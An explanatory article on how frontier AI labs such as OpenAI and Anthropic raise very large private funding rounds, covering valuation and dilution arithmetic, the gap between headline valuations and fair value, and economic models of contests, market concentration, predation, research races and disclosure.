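# Very large private funding rounds for frontier AI labs: effects on competition, secrecy and the race

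## How frontier labs raise money and what a valuation measures

Frontier labs are companies, or divisions of companies, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, or that investors fund to do so. The best-known independent ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A few of these labs have funded their work by selling shares in private funding rounds. A round is a sale of new shares, or of claims that turn into shares, to a group of investors on common terms. The sums raised are larger than any before them in venture capital. OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025 was the largest on record at the time, according to PitchBook figures cited by Fortune (2025). A year later, OpenAI raised three times as much.

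Funding rounds this large may determine which developers can afford to compete, how much outsiders can learn about a lab's work, and how fast each lab believes it has to move to stay ahead of the others. Much of the evidence on these questions relies on a few financial figures, above all the valuation, which measures something narrower than it appears to.

### What the money is for

A lab pays for highly paid researchers and for compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models, well before customers pay for the result. Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 in its prospectus (Form S-1), the document a company must file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) put the company's operating loss for 2025 at more than $8 billion. In the last quarter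 of that year, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

Anthropic's finances then turned around quickly. In the second quarter of 2026 it had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in compute costs, and over the first half of the year its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash. Yet it raised $65 billion in May.

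The reason is contracts for future capacity. Tully counts seven in the prospectus, worth $630 billion, of which 70% is non-cancellable. Anthropic therefore has to pay some $441 billion whether or not it needs the capacity, and it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, puts total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. OpenAI is in a similar position. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, relays a July report of more than $665 billion in chip and data center commitments.

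A compute commitment of this size depends on sales that do not exist yet, so a supplier has good reason to want a customer that looks able to pay even if those sales fall short. At Anthropic, at least, investors' money now serves more to back such commitments than to cover losses. The company's need for that money may grow because it has started in some cases to buy its own chips rather than rent finished data centers, and chips and other equipment account for around 80% of a data center's cost.

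### How a private round works

Typically, one or more lead investors negotiate a share price with the company, and others join on the same terms. They usually buy convertible preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. If the lab fails or is sold cheaply, preferred holders collect their original investment before common holders get anything. If the lab does well, preferred holders convert to common shares and take a proportional part of the gains.

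Some investors lend instead, through convertible notes, which are loans that can later turn into shares. Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the first half of 2026 under standard accounting rules, and Tully attributes the vast bulk of it to notes of this kind. Mowshowitz explains that the company had to revalue the notes because its stock had gone up, making the noteholders' claim on its shares more valuable. The increase was recorded as a cost, though no cash left the company.

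The announced size of a round can also include money that investors will pay only if certain conditions are met. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026): $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip company NVIDIA and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Walker's *OpenAI Raised 110 Billion Is That Really Venture Capital* (2026) lists Amazon's share as $30 billion, but the three amounts would then total only $90 billion. The Republic reported that Amazon would start with $15 billion and invest the other $35 billion under preset conditions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that the later investment depends on a stock market listing or a technological milestone.

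The $65 billion that Anthropic (2026) announced includes $15 billion that hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, had already committed. Anyone who adds up the amounts in press releases over the years will therefore count some dollars twice.

Investors can also buy shares from employees and other existing holders. Private companies sometimes arrange these sales so that staff can cash out some of their shares before the company goes public. The company issues no new shares and receives no money. Existing holders can also sell shares in a public offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company will receive no proceeds from shares sold by existing stockholders. So a report that investors "bought $5 billion of shares" in a lab may mean that the lab received the money or that existing shareholders did.

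### Dilution, and why a high valuation makes everything cheaper

Every funding round has two valuations. The pre-money valuation is the company's agreed worth before the new cash arrives. The post-money valuation adds that cash, and equals the price of the newest share multiplied by the total number of shares, including those just sold. OpenAI's round of early 2026, for example, started from a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. By the end of March, more investors had joined and the round totaled $122 billion, giving a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

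The new investors' part of the company follows directly:

slice sold = sum raised ÷ post-money valuation

The new investors' share of OpenAI is 122 ÷ 852, or 14.3%. Earlier shareholders split the other 85.7%, so each of their stakes shrinks by about a seventh, an effect called dilution.

Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, so investors in the round received 6.7% of the company. Three months earlier, its valuation had been $380 billion (Quartz, 2026). At a post-money valuation of $380 billion, the same $65 billion would have bought 17.1%. A founder who owned 10% before the round would own 9.3% after it at the higher valuation and 8.3% at the lower one.

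A high valuation makes equity capital cheap, in the sense that the lab sells only a small share of itself to raise the money and never has to repay it. Borrowed money has to be repaid with interest. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes covering Anthropic's rent on Broadcom chips carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of falling due in cash. At that rate, a debt doubles in about eight years.

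The same arithmetic applies to anything else a lab pays for in shares. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised its first $2 billion at a valuation of about $12 billion. If it granted a researcher $10 million in stock at that valuation, its owners would give up a share of the company about eighty times as large as Anthropic's owners would for the same grant at $965 billion. If each lab bought a start-up for $5 billion in new shares, Anthropic's owners would give up about half a percent of their company, while the owners of Thinking Machines would give up about 29%.

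A valuation works partly as a currency, because a lab can use its shares to pay engineers and buy start-ups. A lab whose valuation doubles gains purchasing power over its rivals without raising more money, but only while engineers and the sellers of start-ups accept the shares at the headline price.

### The main rounds

OpenAI's early funding is the hardest to determine. OpenAI (2019) announced $1 billion from Microsoft, which also became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2023) described the next large deal only as "multi-billion dollar" and mentioned a further Microsoft investment in 2021 without giving the amount. The valuations on record are from later rounds: $157 billion in October 2024 (Fortune, 2024) and $300 billion in OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025).

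OpenAI's latest round is still incomplete. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Deutscher expects up to $9 billion more to follow. *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026) puts Anthropic's February round at $30 billion. Anthropic's prospectus of October 26 left the number of shares and the price range blank, so the table's only figure for the listing is the value of about $1.5 trillion that some investors put on it in early November, according to Reuters.

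| Lab | Date | Sum | Valuation | Lead or main investors | Slice sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jul 2019 | $1B | not announced | Microsoft | unknown |
| OpenAI | Jan 2023 | "multi-billion" | not announced | Microsoft | unknown |
| OpenAI | Oct 2024 | $6.6B | $157B | Thrive Capital | 4.2% |
| OpenAI | Mar 2025 | $40B | $300B | SoftBank | 13.3% |
| OpenAI | Feb–Mar 2026 | $122B | $852B | Amazon, NVIDIA, SoftBank | 14.3% |
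| OpenAI | Nov 2026 | $11B so far | $1.25T | SoftBank, MGX | 0.9% |
| Anthropic (Series F) | Sep 2025 | $13B | $183B | ICONIQ | 7.1% |
| Anthropic (Series G) | Feb 2026 | $30B | $380B | GIC, Coatue | 7.9% |
| Anthropic (Series H) | May 2026 | $65B | $965B | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | 6.7% |
| Anthropic (listing) | filed Oct 2026 | blank in the filing | about $1.5T, some investors' estimate | public investors | unknown |
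| xAI | Jan 2026 | $20B | not announced | Valor, Fidelity, Qatar Investment Authority | unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Jul 2025 | $2B | about $12B | Andreessen Horowitz | about 17% |

Anthropic sold between 6.7% and 7.9% of itself in each of three private rounds over nine months, and the amount investors paid for a stake of that size rose from $13 billion to $65 billion. Thinking Machines sold a stake more than twice as large for $2 billion.

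Elon Musk's xAI can't be included in this kind of comparison after January 2026, because it merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* values the combined business at $1.25 trillion. Investors in SpaceX now buy into rockets, satellites and an AI lab together, so the price they pay is a poor measure of what the lab would be worth alone.

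### Why a headline valuation is not a market price

For a public company with one class of share, multiplying the share price by the number of shares gives the market value of its equity. In a private company, the same calculation takes the price of the newest preferred shares, which reflects their floor, and applies it to common shares that have no floor. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) worked out how much difference this makes.

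Their method, which a working paper by Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) sets out in full, starts from what a preferred share pays. Suppose an investor puts in an amount I at a post-money valuation P, and the company is later sold for X. With standard terms and no other investors to pay first, the investor gets

max { (I ÷ P) × X , min (I, X) }

The first term is what the investor gets by converting to common shares and taking a proportional part of the sale price. The second is what the investor gets by not converting, which is the original investment back, or whatever is available if the sale brings in less. The investor picks the larger. In a large enough stock market listing, preferred shares usually have to convert, and investors lose the right to their original money back unless the contract preserves it.

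The scholars then assume that the investor paid a fair price for this package, that the company's value has an annual volatility of 90%, and that the company is sold or listed after four years on average. They solve for the company value today that makes the package worth I. In their standard example, an investor puts $100 million into a company at a $1 billion valuation. By their calculation the company is worth $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. If the company promises the investor double its money back in a sale, the overstatement rises to 94%.

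To apply this to real companies, the scholars needed the actual terms, which are in the charters that companies file with the state where they incorporate. Lawyers and law students coded the documents by hand. The scholars found 156 US venture-backed companies with a reported valuation above $1 billion and dropped 21 because a charter or key detail was missing, which left 135. In the published version, reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were more than 100% above. A company at that 48% average is worth about two-thirds of its reported valuation. Other figures circulate because the study went through several drafts. The 2017 working paper had an average of 50% and a median of 37%, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) described an even earlier version with 116 companies.

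The scholars' best example is the payments company Square, which sold preferred shares at $15.46 in October 2014. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gives the $6 billion valuation that newspapers reported. Under the scholars' model, the company was worth $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square went public at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money. The 2014 investors received $93 million in extra shares because their contract had guaranteed them a return. In August 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX raised its reported valuation by 36% by promising new investors twice their money back, but the scholars estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

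Employees are the most likely to misread these valuations. Many value a stock option at the latest round's share price minus the exercise price. By that method, a typical Square option was worth $6.34, but the model valued it at $2.85. A lab that pays its staff in shares benefits from this mistake, because they may accept a grant as worth $10 million when it is worth considerably less.

The 48% figure does not carry over to frontier labs, because the companies in the sample had an average headline valuation of about $3.3 billion and raised money before 2018, and the overstatement depends on each contract. The mechanism should carry over, though, as should the less famous result that the overstatement is smaller when new investors buy a larger part of a company, because their own money then makes up more of its value. In the standard example, the overstatement drops to 14% if the investor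 puts in $400 million instead of $100 million, and rises to 44% if it puts in $10 million. Other things equal, investors' purchase of 14.3% of OpenAI in early 2026 is stronger evidence of the company's worth than the purchase of 0.9% in November, though how much stronger depends on what protections the November investors got.

Even if all shares were identical, a private price would still be set by negotiation with a few buyers. Some of these are strategic investors, which also sell to the lab or compete with it. NVIDIA may reasonably pay more for a stake in OpenAI than a pension fund would, because OpenAI buys its chips. The price also depends on how much the company tries to sell. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI first sought up to $30 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, then settled for $11 billion, so far, at $1.25 trillion.

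Estimates of Anthropic's stock market value varied widely even after its prospectus was published. In late October, Tully wrote of an anticipated $1.8 to $2 trillion. In early November, Reuters reported that some investors expected about $1.5 trillion, and Deutscher wrote that one shareholder had suggested a figure closer to $1 trillion. These estimates were made within two weeks of each other by people who could read the company's accounts, so the uncertainty must be even greater for a lab that publishes none.

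### Four things a lab can keep secret

A company that raises money privately has to answer its investors' questions, but it can do so under a confidentiality agreement. For most of the history of venture capital, companies stayed private for a fairly short time. Gornall and Strebulaev note that successful start-ups used to go public within three to eight years of their first venture funding. This was presumably in part because only public markets could supply very large sums. Private rounds of tens of billions remove that reason to go public. The information that stays hidden as a result is of at least four kinds, which different people want for different reasons.

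Private funding most directly hides a lab's finances. When investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in 2024, Fortune noted that the company did not disclose its financial results, and outsiders had to rely on leaked revenue figures. Anthropic kept its accounts confidential even after it began the process of going public. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a draft prospectus to the regulator, and the public version followed on October 26.

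A lab's aims cover what kind of system it is trying to build, by what plan, and for whose benefit. Most labs publish a mission statement, and Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Outsiders can learn little from such statements about what a lab intends to do next year.

Rivals could copy a lab's methods if it published them, so the lab has a commercial reason to keep its research secret even if it has no danger to hide. But that research also includes safety results, and secrecy can keep outside scientists from checking the lab's safety claims.

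Internal models are models that a lab uses but has not released. Outsiders may not know that such a model exists, or may know little more than its name. In May 2026, the public had heard of Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and the company was discussing the model's hacking abilities with the White House, but most people could not try it.

A lab can disclose some things about itself while keeping others secret. A lab listed on a stock market must publish its accounts but can keep its training methods and internal models largely private. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised billions of dollars privately, states its aim in its name but publishes almost nothing else.

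## What economic models predict about capital and competition

A large funding round could change competition among frontier labs in several ways. Rivals might spend more to keep up, or the cost of competing might rise until only a few labs can pay it. A rich lab might outlast a poor one, or a lagging lab might quit because it decides it can't catch up. Economists modeled each of these effects before frontier labs existed, and the four models predict different outcomes after one lab raises $65 billion.

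### Spending to win a prize

In economics, a contest is a situation where rivals spend money to improve their chance of winning something, and the losers don't get their money back. Lawsuits and lobbying are standard examples. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, starts from a simple version in which each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In that version, a lab that spends $30 billion while its rivals together spend $70 billion would have a 30% chance.

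Suppose a lab spends x, its rivals together spend y, and the prize is worth V. The lab's expected profit is

V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

An extra dollar raises the lab's chance of winning by y ÷ (x + y)², so the lab keeps spending until V times that amount has fallen to one dollar. If all n labs are alike, y equals (n − 1) times x, and each lab spends

x = V(n − 1) ÷ n²

For a prize of 100, two labs spend 25 each, or 50 in total. Four labs spend 18.75 each, or 75 in total. With more rivals, each lab therefore spends less but total spending rises, and each lab's expected profit falls from 25 to 6.25. If every lab cut its spending in half, their chances of winning would stay the same and all of them would be better off, but a lab that did so alone would be less likely to win.

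Capital costs some labs more than others because, as the dilution arithmetic showed, a lab with a lower valuation gives up more equity for each dollar it spends. In Corchón's version of the model for unequal rivals, suppose three labs compete for a prize of $100, and each dollar of spending costs two of them $1 and the third $1.50. The first two spend about $24.50 each and the third spends about $8, which gives it a 14% chance of winning. If each dollar costs the third lab $2, it does best to spend nothing. Cheaper capital can therefore let labs push out a rival without a price war or exclusive contract.

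The model gives a less clear prediction about whether one lab's spending leads the others to spend more. With two labs and a prize of 100, a lab whose rival spends 25 does best to spend 25 too. If the rival commits to spending 49, the lab's best response falls to 21, because spending more would raise its chance of winning by too little to be worth it. In this model, a funding round makes rivals spend more only if it convinces them that the prize is larger than they thought.

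A lab's valuation is not simply investors' estimate of that prize. If it were, the jump in Anthropic's valuation between February and May 2026 would mean that the prize grew two and a half times and that every lab should have raised its spending in proportion.

A lab's valuation reflects only its own expected share of the prize. If two equal labs compete for a prize of 100, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected winnings are 50. If each must raise 25 to compete, it is worth 25 before raising the money and 50 right after. With four equal labs, each is worth 25 after raising money. A given post-money valuation therefore implies a prize twice as large if investors expect four equal contenders rather than two.

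The same arithmetic implies that two equal labs would each sell half of themselves to fund the contest. OpenAI and Anthropic have sold at most 14.3% in any round with known terms. They raise money repeatedly and pay for much of their compute out of revenue, which the model leaves out. Extra spending may also give a lab less of an advantage than the formula assumes.

AI labs may not be competing for a single fixed prize. *Search Contests* (2026) assumes one for simplicity but notes that an AI lab's earnings depend on the quality of what it finds, and that more than one firm can profit. A high valuation may also reflect confidence in one lab rather than in the market, and such confidence doesn't always lead to more spending. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), overconfident players spend less once they overrate their own efforts by a factor larger than the number of their rivals,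 because a player who feels almost certain to win sees little reason to spend more for slightly better odds.

One worry about a bubble is that labs could together spend more than the prize is worth. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that total spending never exceeds the value of the prize on average in equilibrium, where every player responds in the best way to the others. However, *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites a series of laboratory experiments in which people often spent more than the theory predicts.

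### How many labs a market can hold

In the models so far, the number of rivals is fixed. The economist John Sutton studied what determines that number, most famously in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market, such as the cost of training a model that nobody buys.

In the simplest case, each firm pays an entry cost F, and customers then spend a total of S on the firms' products. With n equal firms, each has sales of S ÷ n. Competition also narrows margins as firms enter, and under a standard assumption about how firms set output, the margin is 1 ÷ n of the price. Each firm therefore earns S ÷ n² before its entry cost. Firms keep entering until this equals F, so

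n = √(S ÷ F)

If entry costs $10 billion and customers spend $160 billion over the life of a model generation, the market supports four firms. If customers spend four times as much, it supports eight. In both cases, the number of firms is the square root of the ratio of customer spending to entry cost. Corchón gets the same formula for contests, with the prize in place of customer spending and the profit available elsewhere in place of the entry cost.

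Fiercer price competition leads to fewer firms. If customers see two labs' models as identical, the labs will cut prices until neither can recover its training costs, so a lab that expects this won't enter. Very low prices today can therefore be a sign that fewer labs will survive, though customers benefit in the meantime.

The result changes when firms can attract customers by spending more on quality. In a larger market, a better product wins more sales, so each firm has a reason to spend more on quality and its rivals have to follow. The entry cost then grows with the market. If firms always spend a sixteenth of the market's size, there is room for four whether customers spend $160 billion or $16 trillion. Sutton's main finding was that such markets stay concentrated however large they become.

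Frontier AI seems to fit this second case, at least as long as more compute reliably produces better models and customers pay for the improvement. Large funding rounds would then mostly be a result of investors expecting a bigger market and financing the higher cost of serving it. If most customers are happy with last year's quality, though, the extra spending wins few sales and more firms can survive.

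### Outlasting a rival

Sutton's theory assumes that a firm with good prospects can always raise the money to enter. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) studies what happens when investors don't fully trust the people they fund. Investors can discipline managers by threatening to stop funding a firm that performs badly, but this threat gives rivals a reason to make the firm perform badly.

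A set of university teaching slides, *Predatory pricing*, explains the logic with a simplified economic model. Suppose a lab needs $10 billion for its next AI model. If its managers work hard, the AI model has an even chance of earning $26 billion, so the expected profit is $3 billion. If they spend the money on pet projects instead, the AI model fails, but the managers get personal benefits worth $5 billion. Investors can't observe which the managers choose.

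The managers will work hard only if investors leave the lab at least $10 billion when the model succeeds, because an even chance of $10 billion matches the $5 billion benefit they would get from slacking. This leaves at most $16 billion for investors, or $8 billion on average. Investors won't provide more than $8 billion, so the lab needs $2 billion of its own. With less, it can't raise any outside funding, even though the project is profitable.

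In this example, a richer rival that can pay for its own next model could gain by starting a price war. In a normal year, both labs earn $3 billion, and the poorer one gets its funding. In a price war, both earn only $0.5 billion, and the poorer lab falls below the $2 billion it needs. The price war therefore costs the rival $2.5 billion. If the rival then has the market to itself, its next model might earn $36 billion rather than $26 billion. An even chance of that extra $10 billion is worth $5 billion, twice what the price war costs.

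If the poorer lab had begun with $1.5 billion in the bank, it would still have had $2 billion after the price war, and the rival would have sacrificed its profits for nothing. A rival that knows about the reserve has no reason to start a price war, so the lab never has to spend it. The reserve deters rivals only if they know about it, which may be one reason labs announce the size of their rounds even when they disclose little else.

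Cash should also help a lab in other negotiations. Economists have argued that a price war lets the attacker buy its weakened rival more cheaply. A lab that can pay its bills for two years can refuse a low takeover offer or wait for better terms from a cloud supplier or a new investor.

Investors could remove the motive for an attack by promising to fund the lab whatever happens, but then the managers would lose their reason to work hard. In the slides' model, the best contract sets the probability of funding after a bad year as high as possible without making the managers careless. Amazon's conditional $35 billion for OpenAI is broadly this kind of arrangement, and a rival could in principle delay the money by keeping OpenAI from meeting the conditions.

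Economists long doubted that predation happens. John McGee argued in 1958 that the victim should be able to raise more money, and that the predator would profit more from buying the victim than from fighting it. But in Bolton and Scharfstein's model, the victim may fail to raise money even if it is a good firm, because investors can't observe its managers' effort. The usual reply to McGee's second argument is that buying one rival encourages others to enter in the hope of being bought. Predation is still hard to prove, since a lab may charge less than its costs simply to attract customers or to learn from them.

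The model has one rich firm and one poor one. OpenAI and Anthropic are no longer poor, and Google can fund its AI research from the profits of its other businesses. A $65 billion round seems more useful for defending against a company like Google than for attacking it, but it could serve either purpose against a lab that has raised $2 billion.

### When a follower gives up

A well-funded lab may still quit the race if it believes it can't catch up. Christopher Harris and John Vickers modeled races between a leader and a follower in two papers from 1985 and 1987. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) groups these papers with studies of "preemption, leapfrogging, and the discouragement of laggards" in races where firms observe and respond to one another's progress.

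Suppose two labs race for a prize, and each can complete at most one step per quarter. If steps always succeed, a lab that is one step behind can't win as long as the leader keeps going, so it should quit immediately, however much money it has. The leader then no longer has a reason to hurry.

When progress depends partly on luck, a follower can still find it worthwhile to compete. Suppose the prize is worth 100, each step succeeds half the time in any quarter, the leader has one step left, and the follower has two. If both keep trying and a coin toss decides ties, the follower wins one time in six, so its chance is worth about 16.7. The race lasts 1.8 quarters on average. If each quarter costs 5, the follower expects to spend about 9 and stays in, but if each costs 10, it expects to spend about 18 and gives up.

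Doubling the prize has the same effect as halving the cost, so if a leader's funding round makes investors believe in a bigger prize, it may keep followers in the race rather than deter them. This depends on whether a follower can overtake the leader through a lucky result or a new method, or has to repeat every step the leader has taken.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. In the model, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two rivals that finish together wins the commercial prize about 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together. The 55% is a rough estimate, because Gan chose the value of a lead so that racing labs in the model would put half of their compute into research, rather than estimating it from data on past races.

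Races with several stages may also waste less money than simple contests. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) covers two equal players who fight a series of battles for one prize. Their total spending is always less than the prize's value if the rule for choosing the winner could end the contest after a finite number of battles.

### Will the AI market concentrate?

Korinek and Vipra (2024) note in *Concentrating Intelligence* that training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, while running it for one more customer is cheap. They cite estimates that Google spent $130 million on compute to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, and that spending on compute for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. In Sutton's simple formula, a threefold rise in entry costs reduces the number of firms by more than 40% unless the market also grows. Korinek and Vipra see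 a growing tendency toward natural monopoly, in which a single firm can serve the whole market most cheaply, but they find it unclear whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

AI has been compared with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where many firms lost money for years before one or a few survivors took over and earned monopoly profits. AI models lack the network effects that helped concentrate those markets, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But as with the platforms, users are reluctant to switch. Talent adds to the concentration, because researchers like to work where there is a lot of compute, and new labs have to pay extra to hire them away.

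Korinek and Vipra also describe how a lab with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster, an effect that the older platforms didn't have. If progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage grows with each generation. Secrecy strengthens the effect, because rivals can neither use the internal model nor learn how the lab built it.

But the evidence Korinek and Vipra had in late 2024 mostly pointed toward competition. When they circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. About a year later, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months, and observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*,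 found that the use of frontier models is much less concentrated than the supply of chips.

A serious objection to the concentration argument is that followers can imitate a result once they know it is possible, and falling costs let them do so for much less than the leader paid. Developers can also start from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If imitation is quick, a leader has only a short time to earn back its training costs, and investors should eventually become less willing to pay them.

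But the model that the 16 labs surpassed was by then more than a year old. Imitation lowers the cost of matching last year's best models, while the cost of building this year's may keep rising. In Sutton's terms, the market could split in two, with many firms selling good models and only a few selling the best. Large funding rounds matter mainly in the market for the best models, so their effect depends heavily on how much more customers will pay for those models.

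Open weights may also be undependable, because their owners can stop releasing them. Meta released its Llama models openly through 2025 but withheld the weights of Muse Spark in 2026. Xu and colleagues explain such choices with a model in which a company that builds products on a lab's AI gradually learns to use it better, which makes switching to another lab harder. When this effect is strong, the lab does best to charge little at first and earn its money later from customers who stay. A lab with a lot of cash can wait for that money, which a poorer lab may not be able to do.

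### Observations that would separate the models

All four models are compatible with rich labs spending a lot, so high spending alone does little to show which one is right. The models differ more in what they predict about how rivals respond, what happens as the market grows, and which labs leave it.

| Model | After one lab raises a very large round | If the market becomes four times larger | Which lab leaves |
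|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Rivals spend more only if they now expect a larger prize | Spending rises, and up to twice as many labs take part | The one with the most expensive capital |
| Sutton | No direct effect | Twice as many labs if entry costs are fixed, few or no more if costs grow with the market | Any that can't recover its entry cost |
| Bolton and Scharfstein | The lab becomes harder to attack, and poorer rivals become more exposed | No clear prediction | The one short of cash, even if its models are good |
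| Harris and Vickers | Depends on how far apart the labs are | Followers stay in longer | The one too far behind, even if it is rich |

Other labs' valuations should rise if a funding round reveals that the prize is larger than previously thought, and fall if the round only strengthens the lab that raised the money. Private valuations change too rarely to provide a good test of this, but daily share prices could provide one once several labs trade on stock markets.

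Price changes could help to identify predation. Bolton and Scharfstein's model implies that rich labs cut prices when a poorer rival is about to seek funding, and benefit after the rival leaves the market. If prices fall steadily with costs, regardless of who is raising money, that would suggest ordinary competition.

Labs that quit may be the most informative cases. In 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models played an important role in these deals. That fits Sutton's theory, but a lab can also find costs too high because its investors have lost patience or because it has fallen too far behind. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how good the lab's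 unreleased models were, how much cash it had left, and what its investors had offered before it gave up.

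## What economic models predict about secrecy

A lab that has found a better way to train AI models wants investors to know about it, because they will then pay more for its shares. But the details that would convince investors would also help its rivals. Bhattacharya and Ritter (1983), in *Innovation and Communication*, modeled this dilemma for firms that compete in research. According to their 1980 summary of the work, a firm can't explain its idea to potential investors without also informing potential competitors, but if it keeps the idea to itself, it has to sell its shares for less than they are worth.

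### Convincing investors without helping rivals

Suppose a lab's new method makes it worth $100 billion, including the $10 billion it is about to raise. Investors who don't know about the method would value the lab at $50 billion. If the lab says nothing, it has to sell 20% of itself, and its owners keep 80% of $100 billion, or $80 billion. If it explains the method and nobody copies it, it sells 10%, and the owners keep $90 billion. Silence costs the owners $10 billion, so the lab should explain its method only if copying by rivals would cost them less than that.

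More generally, a lab can accept a loss from copying of up to

sum raised × (true value ÷ value that investors assume − 1)

If the same lab raised $25 billion at the same two valuations, it could accept a loss of $25 billion from revealing its work, so a larger round gives an undervalued lab more reason to reveal it. But if investors already assume the lab is worth $100 billion, it gains nothing by revealing its work. A lab whose founders are famous enough for investors to assume the best can therefore raise a lot of money while revealing very little.

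The firms in Bhattacharya and Ritter's model can reveal part of what they know and let investors infer the rest. This works because a firm with poor ideas has little to show. But competitors can use whatever the firm reveals, which makes them more likely to reach the innovation, or to reach it sooner.

In *The Financing of R&D and Innovation*, a survey of the research, Hall and Lerner (2009) explain that investors who can't tell good projects from bad ones demand a higher return from all of them, much as buyers pay less for every used car when any of them might be a lemon. Hall and Lerner think fuller disclosure does little to solve this, because rivals can easily imitate the inventions a firm reveals. They also cite surveys from the 1980s, however, in which copying a new manufacturing invention could cost 50% to 75% as much as the original. They find better evidence of expensive capital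 for small and new firms than for large ones. The choice between revealing inventions and paying more for capital should therefore be harder for a start-up with no product than for OpenAI, since investors can try ChatGPT for themselves.

Baruffaldi and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information and R&D Disclosure*, tested whether companies publish more research when investors know less about them. They studied companies that were followed by fewer stock analysts after brokerage houses merged or closed. These companies soon began to publish more scientific papers than comparable companies, and the increase lasted. It was concentrated among companies that were short of money or had less to lose from disclosure.

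This suggests that a lab with $65 billion of new money has one less reason to publish. But the companies in the study had analysts following them, and a private lab can show its work to a few investors in confidence instead of publishing it.

### Telling one investor

In Bhattacharya and Chiesa's model (*Proprietary Information, Financial Intermediation and Research Incentives*, 1995), a firm's technical knowledge stays hidden from its competitors if the firm borrows from a single bank, but may spread to them if it borrows from several lenders.

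In the earlier example, suppose that explaining the method openly would cost the lab $15 billion because rivals would copy much of it. Its owners would then keep $75 billion, less than the $80 billion they get by staying silent. Now suppose a single investor agrees to study the method in confidence and offers $10 billion for 13% of the lab. That price undervalues the lab, but its owners keep $87 billion.

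Yosha (1995), in *Information Disclosure Costs and the Choice of Financing Source*, found that when financing from one source and financing from several differ in cost, the better firms choose a single financier because they have more to lose from a leak. The paper is about small and medium-sized firms, but the logic applies to any lab with a valuable secret. It also means that confidential funding can still reveal that a lab has such a secret. If an investor pays $10 billion for 13% of a lab that everyone else expected to be valued at $50 billion, the price implies a valuation of about $77 billion. If that price becomes public, rivals can infer that an investor who saw the lab's method thought it was valuable, even though they still don't know the method.

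Very large rounds make a suitable investor harder to find. Few companies can invest $30 billion on their own, and some of those that can are cloud or chip companies that also deal with the lab's rivals. Such an investor may learn a lot, as when NVIDIA got a private look at Safe Superintelligence's research. A confidentiality agreement can stop the investor from passing on documents, but when its staff design their own products or negotiate with another lab, they can't forget what they saw.

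An investor in several labs may also influence how they compete. Bhattacharya and Chiesa explored whether a bank that lends to several inventive firms could help them collude, for example by keeping prices high. A chip supplier has a different interest, because it sells more chips if every lab believes the others are close behind. It could therefore gain by making the race look tighter than it is, though this possible motive doesn't show that any supplier has done so.

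### What investors infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a firm with good news gains nothing by hiding it. Suppose that labs are worth anything from $0 to $100 billion, with every value equally likely, and that each can prove its value for free. If they all stayed silent, investors would value each at the average, $50 billion. Every lab worth more than that would prove it. Investors would realize that the remaining labs are worth only $25 billion on average, so those worth more than $25 billion would prove their value too. This continues until only the worst labs are silent, a process economists call unraveling.

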